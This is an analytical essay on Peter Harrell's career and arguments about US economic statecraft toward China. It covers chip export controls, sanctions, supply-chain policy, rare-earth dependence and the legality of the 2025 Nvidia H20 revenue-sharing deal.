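# Peter Harrell on chip export controls and US economic statecraft

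## Harrell's career and the policy tools he writes about

Peter E. Harrell is an American lawyer and former official who works on economic statecraft, the use of trade, finance, investment and technology rules to reach foreign policy goals. He worked on sanctions at the State Department under President Obama and on international economics in the Biden White House. Since then he has written and testified about how the United States should use its economic power against China, including through controls on selling advanced chips, the 2025 deal that let Nvidia sell its H20 chip there, and limits on investment, data and Chinese technology. His views carry weight mainly because he has used many of these tools in government and several congressional committees have called him as a witness.

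Harrell reported for Congressional Quarterly and worked on Obama's 2008 campaign before he joined the State Department in 2009, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's biography, *Peter Harrell*. He spent three years on the Policy Planning Staff, where he helped develop Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's economic statecraft agenda. From 2012 to 2014 he was deputy assistant secretary for counter threat finance and sanctions. In that job he helped build the sanctions against Iran, Russia and Syria and ease those on Myanmar, according to Perry World House's biography of him. He then went into private legal practice and joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, as an adjunct fellow.

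He returned to government in January 2021 as the White House's senior director for international economics, a post shared between the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, and stayed through 2022. By Carnegie's account, he co-led the administration's review of supply chains, led negotiations with the European Union on a data privacy agreement, represented the White House on the committee that screens foreign investment, and worked on the sanctions and export controls that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The October 2022 controls on chip sales to China, which BIS issued while he was still in office, appear neither on that list nor in the biography from Georgetown Law, where he has been a visiting scholar. Biographies like these are better evidence of what someone worked on than of how much he decided.

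Harrell has since left Carnegie. By September 2026, when he gave his *Testimony From Peter Harrell on Tools to Counter the CCP's Industrial Policy* to a House committee, he was a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. He has also hosted a podcast, Security Economics, and advised companies and investors on sanctions, export controls and other regulatory risks. This advisory work gives him a practical sense of how firms respond to rules. But a client may gain or lose from a policy he discusses, and readers cannot easily check because neither biography names his clients.

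### The tools

An export control bans selling certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most US export controls. Its rules on chipmaking equipment, for example, limit which machines an American manufacturer may ship to a factory in China.

The Entity List restricts exports by buyer. BIS names foreign firms and other bodies on it, and exporters then need a licence to supply them. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei has been on the list since May 2019. BIS can still grant licences, and between 2018 and 2023 it approved about $335 billion in applications involving listed parties in China. Export Compliance Daily cited that figure in *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected to Constrain China Tech*, its account of a 2024 interview with Harrell. He acknowledged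 there that allies notice when the United States enacts tough rules and then creates many loopholes, which makes it harder to ask them for controls that will cost their own companies revenue.

If the United States controlled only American goods, Chinese buyers could turn to suppliers elsewhere. The foreign direct product rule makes this harder by extending US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Wilse-Samson uses chips as an example in *Foundations of Economic Statecraft*. If a factory outside the United States makes a chip with American equipment, US rules can stop the chip from reaching a designated Chinese firm, even if no American company takes part in the sale. The rule works because nobody can make the most advanced chips at scale without American equipment, software and intellectual property. That equipment is a chokepoint, a product that a rival needs and cannot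 readily get elsewhere.

Sanctions restrict dealings with a particular person, company or government. Many are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency. Under one sanctions programme, Americans may not invest in the publicly traded securities of firms that the US government lists as Chinese military-industrial complex companies. Secondary sanctions penalise firms in third countries that deal with a sanctioned target.

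CFIUS, the committee on which Harrell represented the White House, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. It can let a purchase go ahead under a mitigation agreement, in which the parties promise to limit the risk, or it can persuade them to give up the deal. Only the president can legally block a deal, as Harrell explained in the 2024 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter run by Jordan Schneider. The other guest, Nazak Nikakhtar, who was acting head of BIS in the first Trump administration, doubted that any Chinese company would keep a mitigation agreement and suggested that presidents lean towards bans or forced sales.

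Harrell emphasizes combining tools from different departments. In ChinaTalk, he gave the example of cargo cranes. Chinese companies dominate the market, and their cranes track incoming cargo and can send the data back to China. In 2024 the Coast Guard made it harder for American ports to buy new ones. Meanwhile, the administration used money from the infrastructure law to encourage a Japanese manufacturer to build cranes in the United States, whereas a ban alone would have left ports short of suppliers.

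### The 2020 report on economic coercion

Before he joined the White House, Harrell set out a version of this view with Elizabeth Rosenberg and Ashley Feng in CNAS's *A New Arsenal for Competition* (2020). The report covers restrictions on trade, investment and finance that aim to impose costs on a target or win concessions from it, which they called coercive economic measures. He had already co-written CNAS's *China's Use of Coercive Economic Measures* (2018), which described how China punished other countries by restricting trade, encouraging boycotts and cutting off tourism.

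In the 2020 report, Harrell and his co-authors mainly argued that the United States could not simply isolate an economy as large and connected as China's, even though American pressure had done real damage to the economies of Iran, Venezuela and Turkey. They cited the trade war, in which US tariffs contributed to a fall of about 20 percent in Chinese exports to the United States, but China's total exports in 2019 were flat because sales elsewhere grew. Huawei also reported higher revenue in 2019 than in 2018 despite the American restrictions, though this is thin evidence because the company had been on the Entity List for only part of the year. The export figures are better evidence that a country acting alone mostly redirects trade.

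They also thought that the Trump administration had not decided what it wanted. The legal notice on Huawei linked the restrictions to alleged violations of Iran sanctions, while other public statements linked them to China's ambitions in 5G networks, and Trump himself suggested that a trade deal could resolve the matter. A government under pressure has little reason to make concessions if it cannot tell which ones would end the pressure. They therefore asked for clearer objectives and signals, better estimates of cost, and coordination with allies. Harrell has continued to write and speak about allies. In July 2025 he published a journal article on how Trump's trade agreements could reduce American and allied economic ties with China, and that October he joined a podcast from CNAS (2025) on why export controls belong in formal trade deals.

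Another recommendation was that the United States assess its own vulnerability to Chinese coercion. At the time, China had generally avoided coercing the United States directly. It had put more pressure on allies such as Canada and Australia, mostly by informal means such as stalling licences and inventing quality problems. But Harrell and his co-authors noticed that Beijing was also starting to build formal tools, including a list of "unreliable" foreign entities.

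### The 2021 supply chain review

Harrell worked on the vulnerabilities in government, where he co-led the review of American supply chains that President Biden ordered in 2021. The review, whose first report came out that June, covered semiconductors, large-capacity batteries for vehicles and grid storage, critical minerals, and pharmaceuticals, including their active ingredients.

Three years later, Harrell told ChinaTalk that progress had been "quite good" in semiconductors and batteries, and he credited the Inflation Reduction Act (the Biden administration's main climate and energy law) and the Energy Department's loan office. Progress on critical minerals was mixed. The country needs very large amounts of them for energy, defence and industry, but mine permits take a very long time to get and many groups oppose new mines. Harrell wanted the president to tell those groups that a mine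 has to be environmentally sustainable, but that the country does have to build it. Medicines had seen the least progress, partly because officials were at first busy with COVID.

Harrell was assessing his own work and offered no production figures, but he rated half of it as weak. Schneider was more critical, complaining that the supply chain reports mostly cited industry sources and had little independent government research behind them. Harrell replied that for a report to be carried out, mid-level officials need to support the plan while it is being drafted, and the people who wrote it should stay to execute it. By that standard, his own departure at the end of 2022, about eighteen months after the report, would not have helped its execution.

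Nikakhtar thought the review had picked the right sectors but relied too heavily on incentives. She argued that even with a subsidy, companies hesitate to build a plant if they expect Chinese competitors to undercut it once it opens, so the June 2021 report should have promised price protection as well as subsidies. She added that international agreements on minerals would achieve little while the United States and its partners lacked commercial processing capacity.

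Harrell agreed that if the United States pays for a minerals processing plant or a factory for older types of chip, and China subsidises its own producers and floods the market, the American plant cannot make money and the subsidy is wasted. So he wants tariffs or other barriers alongside the incentives. His precedent is the Reagan administration's chip policy in the 1980s, which supported American companies through the SEMATECH consortium and also pushed Japan to stop selling chips below cost and to open its own market. He also praised the 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric vehicles for keeping out the flood of cheap cars that Europe had seen.

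Harrell does not support all tariffs. He told ChinaTalk that he was "deeply skeptical" of Trump's proposal for a 10 percent tariff on imports from every country, which would raise the price of Mexican avocados and European-made Ozempic for little strategic benefit. Nikakhtar was willing to go much further in separating the US and Chinese economies. She cited an internal Commerce Department exercise that put the short-run cost of total decoupling at 3 to 5 percent of US GDP, with large gains later. Schneider found the figure suspiciously low and did not want to dismiss what consumers and firms had gained from trade with China. Harrell replied that earlier tariffs had not caused the disaster critics predicted, and that companies can diversify without major disruption if the process is orderly and gives them time. Whether it is orderly also depends on China.

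### Rare earths and the minerals gap

Rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements, are used in the heat-resistant magnets in electric motors, guided weapons and fighter jets. According to the briefing *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, China controls about 60 percent of the world's rare earth mining, over 90 percent of refining and nearly 90 percent of finished permanent magnets. In 2025, China retaliated against Trump's tariffs by sharply cutting exports of critical minerals to the United States and the EU.

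On October 9 of that year China's Ministry of Commerce went further, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to re-export goods made outside China that contained Chinese rare earths. S&P Global's *Rare earth restrictions reignite US-China trade war* (2025) put the threshold at 0.1 percent. The new rules also covered goods made abroad with Chinese technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology. The law firm Mayer Brown noted the similarity to US regulations in *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). It also reported that a ministry spokesman presented the measures partly as a response to an American rule of September 29 that extended restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.

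Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff. The two governments then reached a trade agreement, and in November China suspended the October controls for a year, as Huld (2025) recounts in *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* In June 2026 China barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, Khalid (2026) wrote in *China Strikes Back at the Pentagon's Rare Earth Bet*. China no longer showed the restraint towards the United States that Harrell and his co-authors had described in 2020, and it was now using formal instruments.

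The 2021 review identified the right weakness, but four years of work did not remove it, so "mixed" looks like a generous grade in hindsight. Some of the delay is hard to avoid. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* estimates that most of the new projects in the United States and allied countries will not reach scale before about 2035.

Harrell addressed the problem before the House Select Committee on China on September 16, 2026. Citing the 2025 cuts, he argued that the United States cannot end overnight a dependence that built up over 15 to 20 years without shutting down its own manufacturing, so new supply has to grow while the old supply continues. He pointed to the Defense Department's support for mining and processing neodymium, a rare earth used in magnets, as a model. The department combined grants, loans and equity stakes with offtake agreements, which are commitments to buy what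 a project produces. This repeats his 2024 argument, with a guaranteed buyer serving some of the purpose of a tariff. Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, similarly argues that supply-side measures alone will fail.

He also advised working with Canada, Brazil and countries in Africa, training workers, and funding research into better alternatives instead of copying Chinese processing methods. He mentioned the magnets without rare earths being developed at the University of Minnesota. He had told ChinaTalk a similar story from the Second World War, when Japan's invasion of British Malaya cut off America's main source of rubber. Henry Ford tried to set up a new supply in Brazil, but the solution was synthetic rubber, which the Roosevelt administration got the big tyre and rubber companies to develop together.

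Harrell also asked for a federal survey of which products the United States has to import and which of those come from China, modeled on an exercise Australia completed several years ago. The 2021 review had started with four sectors.

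## Lessons from the chip controls on China, 2019–2024

Harrell drew his lessons from the chip controls when he testified on 23 May 2024 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress (*Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field*, 2024; *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell*, 2024). He examined the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China alongside the sanctions and export controls that the United States and its allies imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

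The United States first targeted individual Chinese companies. In 2019 the Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei to slow its spread through other countries' telecommunications networks, and it added further controls in 2020. The Trump and Biden administrations also restricted other firms, including the chipmaker SMIC. In October 2022 the Biden administration moved to country-wide controls, which cover every buyer in China. A year later it extended them to more types of chip and equipment.

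Harrell thought the controls since October 2022 had "the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy". They had the clear aim of slowing China's chip and AI industries, because both have military uses. He thought the earlier restrictions on Huawei had lacked a clear aim. The newer controls also used chokepoints and covered the whole country. Rules against named firms were getting harder to enforce because outsiders struggle to see what happens inside China's market, where a named firm can get goods through one that isn't named. He expected future controls on other technologies to be country-wide for the same reason.

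He also defended the repeated revisions, arguing that officials who start with narrow controls and widen them as they find gaps run less risk of unintended damage, which could be large given the size of China's economy.

These points all concern the design of the controls. Harrell gave no figures for their effect on Chinese chip output or AI development, and he was judging the work of an administration he had served in. Later evidence is mixed. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025), where Harrell was also a guest, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment cited the Trump administration's estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 AI chips a year, far fewer than Nvidia. He added that nearly every Chinese AI company had named access to advanced chips as its main constraint. But Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering,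 and How to Save Them*, point out that recent Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese developers have kept getting American chips. So the controls have held back China's chip production more clearly than its AI.

### Stockpiling and the wait for allies

Harrell wanted governments to leave as little time as possible between announcing a control and enforcing it. The Trump administration signalled its 2020 controls on Huawei well in advance, and the company used the time to stockpile Western chips. Harrell cited a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei had built up a two-year reserve of the most important American chips. In 2023 Chinese chipmakers sped up their purchases of manufacturing equipment in the months before Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. The controls on Russia generally came into force much faster.

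Harrell also argued that the United States sometimes has to act before its allies. Some in industry and the export control community criticised Washington for restricting chipmaking equipment before Japan and the Netherlands did. Harrell replied that allied governments may be unwilling, for their own political reasons, to act until the United States does. He considered acting first reasonable as long as Washington is talking to its allies and has a plausible plan for getting them to follow. He supported a proposal by another witness, Kevin Wolf, for a senior envoy to do that work.

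These two pieces of advice conflict. If the United States acts first and its allies take a year or more to follow, Chinese buyers have that long to stock up on allied equipment.

That is roughly what happened with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has barred its export to China since 2019. Older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, and pass it through water to sharpen the image. Chipmakers can print finer features with these machines by exposing the same layer of the chip two to four times. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026), SMIC used this method to produce and sell 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any extreme ultraviolet machines.

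Japan, the Netherlands and the United States reportedly reached an informal agreement on these tools in January 2023, but the Netherlands did not extend its controls to advanced immersion and measurement tools until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers acquired close to 90 immersion machines in 2024. They think the machines already in China can print the 1.6 million logic dies (the processor part of an AI chip) that Huawei wants in 2026. Their calculation starts from the machines' theoretical speed, so real output could be much lower. The method is also expensive. SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than that of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and as few as 20 percent of SMIC's chips made this way may work.

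Harrell told the commission that the benefits of stockpiling fade as firms use up what they bought. This holds for chips. Most of the 800,000 AI processors that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 drew on TSMC wafers imported before US sanctions took effect, and that supply is running out. A lithography machine, however, keeps producing for years if someone maintains it. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site in China. Harrell noted in 2024 that the allies had not joined the American ban on servicing such equipment. He treated this as one of several remaining differences, but it now looks like one of the most important. Two years later, Fedasiuk and Torres were still asking for a limit on servicing, along with a country-wide presumption against exporting advanced lithography tools to China. The second request supports Harrell's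 argument for country-wide controls, but it also means that the controls he praised did not apply country-wide to older machines.

Allied cooperation also depends on American consistency. In 2025, the United States decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. After that decision, Janet Egan of CNAS, who used to work on technology policy for the Australian government, told *Scaling Laws* that allies would wonder why they should give up sales to China if the United States might make its own deal with Beijing.

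### Sanctions as a backstop

After the 2022 controls, Russia turned to suppliers in China, Turkey and a few other countries. In December 2023 President Biden responded with Executive Order 14114, which allowed the Treasury to sanction third-country banks that help sell dual-use goods to Russia. A bank risks losing far more from sanctions than it earns from handling such a payment. Harrell noted that Chinese exports to Russia appeared to fall modestly in early 2024 after rising for most of 2023, though he acknowledged that many of the exports continued. A few months of trade data are not enough to show whether the order caused the fall.

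He proposed using secondary sanctions in the same way to back the chip controls. The president or Congress could authorise penalties on companies that sell high-end chips or chipmaking equipment to China from countries outside the American-led controls, and on institutions that facilitate those sales. The sanctions would threaten suppliers that might otherwise replace American and allied ones.

Washington already relied heavily on sanctions. In a working paper the same month, *Has the US reached "peak sanctions"?* (2024), Harrell found that the United States had imposed more than three times as many sanctions a year in 2022 and 2023 as a decade earlier. The Cold War shows the risk of extending them further. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Washington grew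 frustrated with weak enforcement and imposed controls on its allies' companies, which caused political crises within the alliances. Harrell's proposal avoids some of this danger because it would spare countries that join the controls. It would be harder to apply to a friendly country that joins only some of them, as the Netherlands and Japan did.

### Compliance and enforcement

Harrell compared export controls with financial sanctions after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the Treasury and the large banks spent several years rebuilding how they enforced sanctions. Banks investigated their customers more closely and developed systems to spot, report and sometimes stop suspicious transactions. He wanted a similar long-term effort for export controls, with stronger compliance inside companies, more information shared between companies and the government, and more money for BIS and the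 other agencies involved.

Harrell's evidence came mainly from a January 2024 report by the Kyiv School of Economics on Russian military supplies. Russian imports of battlefield goods and critical components fell sharply after the 2022 controls, then recovered as Russia found new suppliers. In late 2023, imports of battlefield goods were still about 10 percent below their pre-war level, and imports of critical components about 29 percent below. Harrell considered this a useful erosion of Russia's arms industry, and argued that Putin would hardly have turned to Iran and North Korea for drones and shells if his own factories had been working as well as his military wanted.

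A 10 percent fall is small for such a broad campaign. But Russia could look for many of its parts among ordinary goods sold in a large world market, whereas the controls on China concentrate on products only a few companies can make. The Russian figures are therefore a better guide to smuggling than to how well a chokepoint works.

The same report examined 2,800 non-Russian components from Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine. Western firms accounted for 95 percent of them and Chinese firms for about 4 percent. Harrell concluded that better compliance by Western companies could matter at least as much as pressure on suppliers in countries like China. He acknowledged that Western firms probably made many of the parts in third countries, where middlemen obtained them. The count records each part's brand but not which seller sent it to Russia, so it cannot show how many sales a more careful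 manufacturer would have caught.

BIS was poorly equipped to help. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the agency's request for more funds during the Biden administration, described agents enforcing the controls with what amounted to Google searches and giant spreadsheets.

Harrell also suggested tracking goods with location tags that have built-in "kill switches", so that a seller or government could see where a part had gone and disable it remotely. Russia was smuggling in spare parts for its Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and he thought the tags could make this much harder over time. They could also make it harder for China to obtain chipmaking equipment covertly.

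Egan was more cautious in a 2025 *Scaling Laws* discussion of similar devices for AI chips. She warned that people could exploit a back door for purposes its designers never intended, so remote control of a chip needs much more research, including on how to make it tamper-proof. She thought checking a chip's location was already feasible. The chip exchanges a signal with a trusted server, and the time this takes gives a rough limit on how far away the chip can be. This would do little about chips sold legally to China, but it could reveal where smugglers were diverting chips bound for other countries. It would also give officials much of the information Harrell wanted without creating a remote control that others could exploit.

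The need for such information became clear in November 2026 with the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024 whether the company had diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

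The New York Times described the handover less favourably, reporting that the Commerce investigators' work stopped suddenly, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) says the newspaper also reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December.

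*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that fifteen security and AI policy specialists have asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips. Whether or not it did, the official timeline supports Harrell's comparison with banks. The government says its own monitoring first detected the suspicious activity, and that Nvidia stopped selling only after investigators asked for records. Under rules like those for banks, the seller would be expected to notice and report a suspicious customer itself. The Justice Department says it has charged seventeen people in six investigations of chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. These cases are evidence of active enforcement, but also that many chips may have got through.

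### Chinese companies outside China

Country-wide controls also do not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres and using them over the internet. Harrell recognised part of this problem in his 2024 testimony, when he said that the United States would still need controls on named firms to reach Chinese companies operating in places such as Southeast Asia. He did not discuss renting chips remotely. Bloomfield and Gordon wrote that by July 2026 leading Chinese AI companies had used the cloud to access billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips.

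On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect four days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or owned by a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across several sites. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers.

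Harrell said to expect this kind of revision. But it came four years after the first country-wide controls, and Chinese developers could train and run models on rented chips in the meantime. The delay weakens his case for starting with narrow controls, because even a year or two can help the other side a great deal in a field that moves as fast as AI. The rule may also leave gaps within the United States. Within days of the rule taking effect, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners.

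On 29 November Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the government would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

### What the controls cost

Harrell accepted that export controls are expensive for American companies. Money spent on compliance cannot go to research or investment, and a company that loses a market will not build a factory at home to serve it. If Washington acts alone too often, foreign manufacturers may also redesign their products to avoid American components, which would weaken American suppliers and future export controls.

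But he thought people often overstate the loss. China accounts for about 29 percent of global chip sales, according to industry figures he cited. Many of those chips go into phones, computers and other products that factories in China assemble for export. If a manufacturer moves assembly to another country, it will still need the chips and will buy them there. Harrell told ChinaTalk later that year that many sales cut off from China would probably move to other markets in this way.

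The argument is stronger for foreign brands that assemble their products in China than for Chinese brands, which are themselves the customers wherever they build their products. According to Bloomfield and Gordon, companies headquartered in China accounted for almost half of Qualcomm's sales in 2025. They also cite Federal Reserve researchers who found that the chip controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. That figure reflects investors' expectations rather than lost sales, but it suggests that investors did not expect other markets to make up the difference.

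Harrell compared the costs of the controls with those of a war. He cited Bloomberg and Atlantic Council studies suggesting that a conflict over Taiwan would do trillions of dollars of damage to the world economy. This comparison helps his case only if the controls make such a war less likely, and he doubted that the threat of new controls would. To get better estimates, he asked Congress to create an economics unit at BIS. The Treasury office that runs financial sanctions had set one up in 2023.

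### Deterrence and innovation

The threat of sanctions failed to stop Putin from invading Ukraine, and Harrell feared that Xi Jinping would likewise be willing to endure them if he decided to attack Taiwan. He had reached a similar view of sanctions in general a year earlier in *The Limits of Economic Warfare* (2023), a Foreign Affairs essay. The war in Ukraine had persuaded him that sanctions can damage a country's finances and industry but rarely make its government change course. Officials had previously come to see sanctions as a way to hurt opponents with little sacrifice, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had seemed to prove that they could also win major concessions.

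Harrell told the commission that fear of losing is what would deter Beijing. Export controls could contribute over the long run by slowing China's military development, so he wanted to extend them well beyond chips. He suggested looking for chokepoints across the White House's list of 18 critical technologies, which includes robotics and advanced materials, and in older industries such as aerospace, where China still relies heavily on Western parts and expertise. Allies had been unlikely to join controls on aerospace, so American firms would have lost sales to European ones. Harrell saw a chance to change that because European officials were angry about China's support for Russian arms production.

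He also endorsed the Biden administration's slogan of a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence", though 18 fields and the aerospace industry seem too broad for a small yard. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the same expansion during the Cold War, when the Pentagon drew up a list of fifteen broad areas of critical technology in the late 1970s. As the restrictions grew, they became harder to enforce and the allies had more reason to defect. Harrell's plan to have allies help choose the technologies would make defection less likely, but each addition would still threaten the sales of another group of companies.

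Harrell's final recommendation was to pay even more attention to innovation at home, because export controls cannot keep China from a technology that it invents first. Cold War history supports this recommendation, since the Soviet Union obtained a good deal of Western technology despite CoCom and fell behind largely because its economy could not use it widely. Chinese companies are able to put the technology they obtain to wide use, and they also improve on it.

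Harrell left open how to pay for more innovation while cutting companies off from a large market. Bloomfield and Gordon propose tax credits for industries that lose sales to export controls, which would support research and give companies less reason to lobby against the rules. The government had less need for such credits during the Cold War because it funded more American research and development itself, 65 percent in 1960 compared with 19 percent in 2024.

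## The 2025 deal to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China

Nvidia designed the H20 to be legal to sell in China. The American controls of 2022 and 2023 limited the computing performance of exported chips, so Nvidia kept the H20 just below the limit and gave it as much fast memory as it could. The chip remained legal to export until the end of the Biden administration, whose officials argued fiercely over whether to ban it. Sam Winter-Levy gave this account in August 2025 on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, where he, Harrell and Janet Egan discussed the chip with Rozenshtein and colleagues. He thought Biden's officials would probably have banned it with another year in office.

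### From a ban to a 15 percent charge

In April 2025, during the trade war over tariffs and critical minerals, the Trump administration told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and implied it would refuse one. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. Accounts conflict over whether the reversal was part of the trade talks or a separate change of mind about the chip.

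In August news broke that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and settled for 15. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the H20 "obsolete" and that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. Trump was also open to selling China a reduced version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

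The reversal raised the same problem that Harrell and his co-authors had seen in Trump's handling of Huawei. If Washington restricts a chip on security grounds during a trade war and then allows its sale for a share of the revenue, Beijing has good reason to think other controls are negotiable too.

### Whether the charge was legal

On *Scaling Laws*, Harrell first cautioned that nobody outside the deal knew what Nvidia had promised. The 15 percent might be a condition of the licence or a pledge to build American factories, and it might apply to gross or net revenue. He had seen the same vagueness in that summer's trade deals with the European Union and Japan, where Washington and its partners described the terms quite differently. He based his analysis on the press reports, which suggested that Nvidia would pay the government in return for its licences.

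If so, he thought the deal was probably illegal under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main legal basis for US export controls. Under 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), the government may not charge a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application or other request under the export control regulations.

Harrell described the ban a little more broadly than its actual wording, as also covering fees for issuing a licence. That wording gives the government some room to argue that Nvidia pays when it sells the chips, after BIS has finished considering the application. The lawyer Vivian Dong rejects this kind of distinction in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). She argues that the charge is a fee connected with the applications because it applies to the sales that the licences authorise. Her reading is better, since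 otherwise BIS could charge whatever it liked by collecting the fee later.

A second problem is that Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution says "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". Harrell traced this clause to colonial anger at British taxes on American exports. He had researched the history and knew of no earlier attempt to tax exports on a large scale. Existing export fees are small and cover the government's costs. Weapons exporters, for example, pay the State Department about $4,000 a year to register, and small exporters can pay less.

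Courts also look at whether a charge covers costs. Dong cites *Trafigura Trading v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court asked whether a charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it matched the services the government provided. A 15 percent share of revenue depends entirely on value and is unrelated to the cost of reviewing an application.

Harrell also explained how he would defend the deal if he were the government's lawyer. The H20 is made in and shipped from Taiwan, so arguably no chip is exported from an American state. Nvidia does send the design out of California, but the design is intellectual property and arguably not an "article".

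Even so, he thought a challenger should probably win, because the clause was clearly intended to cover this kind of tax on what everyone thinks of as an export. But he cited no decision to rebut the point about Taiwan, and Dong concedes that some cases limit the clause to goods shipped from American soil. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. The ban on licence fees is safer ground for a lawsuit because it applies wherever the chips are made.

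Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason (2025) that the charge might also be defended because Section 9 restricts Congress, and the president was imposing the charge. But that defence raises another problem, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. Trump had said he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something". Dong points out that this sounds like raising revenue, which an agency cannot do without authority from Congress.

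### Who could sue

Even a strong legal argument against the deal needs a plaintiff with standing, meaning one that can show the government's action caused it a concrete harm that a court could remedy. Nvidia could point to the money it pays, but Harrell saw why it would not want to sue. It could sell the chips and keep 85 percent of the revenue, or refuse the deal and get nothing from China. He thought Nvidia might recover the charge by raising prices, and would still have a high margin if it didn't, because the H20 was an old design and cheap to make. Egan was less sure that Nvidia could raise prices because she had read that it was already giving Chinese buyers large discounts.

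Harrell thought a competitor or reseller might have standing if it applied for a similar licence and the government demanded 15 percent from it too. When Egan asked whether Nvidia could sue years later to get its money back, Harrell said he had not thought that through. He said there might never be a lawsuit if the deal stayed limited to Nvidia and AMD. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just suggested using the idea more widely, and Harrell expected that if that happened, some company would sue rather than pay.

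Dong thinks many more parties could sue. She argues that the government would not have granted the licences without the payments, so anyone the licences harm can challenge the payments. Those harmed could include rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, AI developers facing stronger Chinese competitors, and American buyers who wait longer for chips.

Harrell's account of the deal makes this harder to prove. He believed that Trump first decided the sales were safe and then saw a chance to take a cut. The administration agreed to the sales in July and the charge became public in August, which fits his account. If the licences would have come anyway, the payments did not cause the harm. Many of the companies on Dong's list also buy their chips from Nvidia, so they may not want to fight it in court.

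Dong's argument for the states avoids the first problem. California and other states tax a share of Nvidia's profits, so a federal charge that reduces those profits also reduces state revenue, whatever the reason for the licences. A state also has less reason to fear upsetting a chip supplier. The strength of its case would depend on its tax law and on whether Nvidia had passed the charge on to its customers. In January 2026, Dong was still calling for someone to sue.

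### What the payment was for

Harrell also objected to the deal on policy grounds. If selling the H20 to China is dangerous, he argued, giving the US government 15 percent of the price does not reduce the danger. The government could instead require Nvidia to weaken the chip further, or control who uses it. He saw the payment as a way to raise money once Trump had accepted the case for selling.

A charge could in theory improve security by raising the chips' price enough that China bought fewer of them. But it would have to be much higher than a charge Nvidia could absorb while still making a good profit.

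Winter-Levy recalled that the April ban had cost Nvidia $15 billion or $16 billion in revenue, and estimated that 15 percent of this was about $600 million. The correct figure for $15 billion is $2.25 billion. That is still only about 0.03 percent of a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion, so Harrell was right that the deal would not bring in a huge amount, though his main objection did not depend on the amount.

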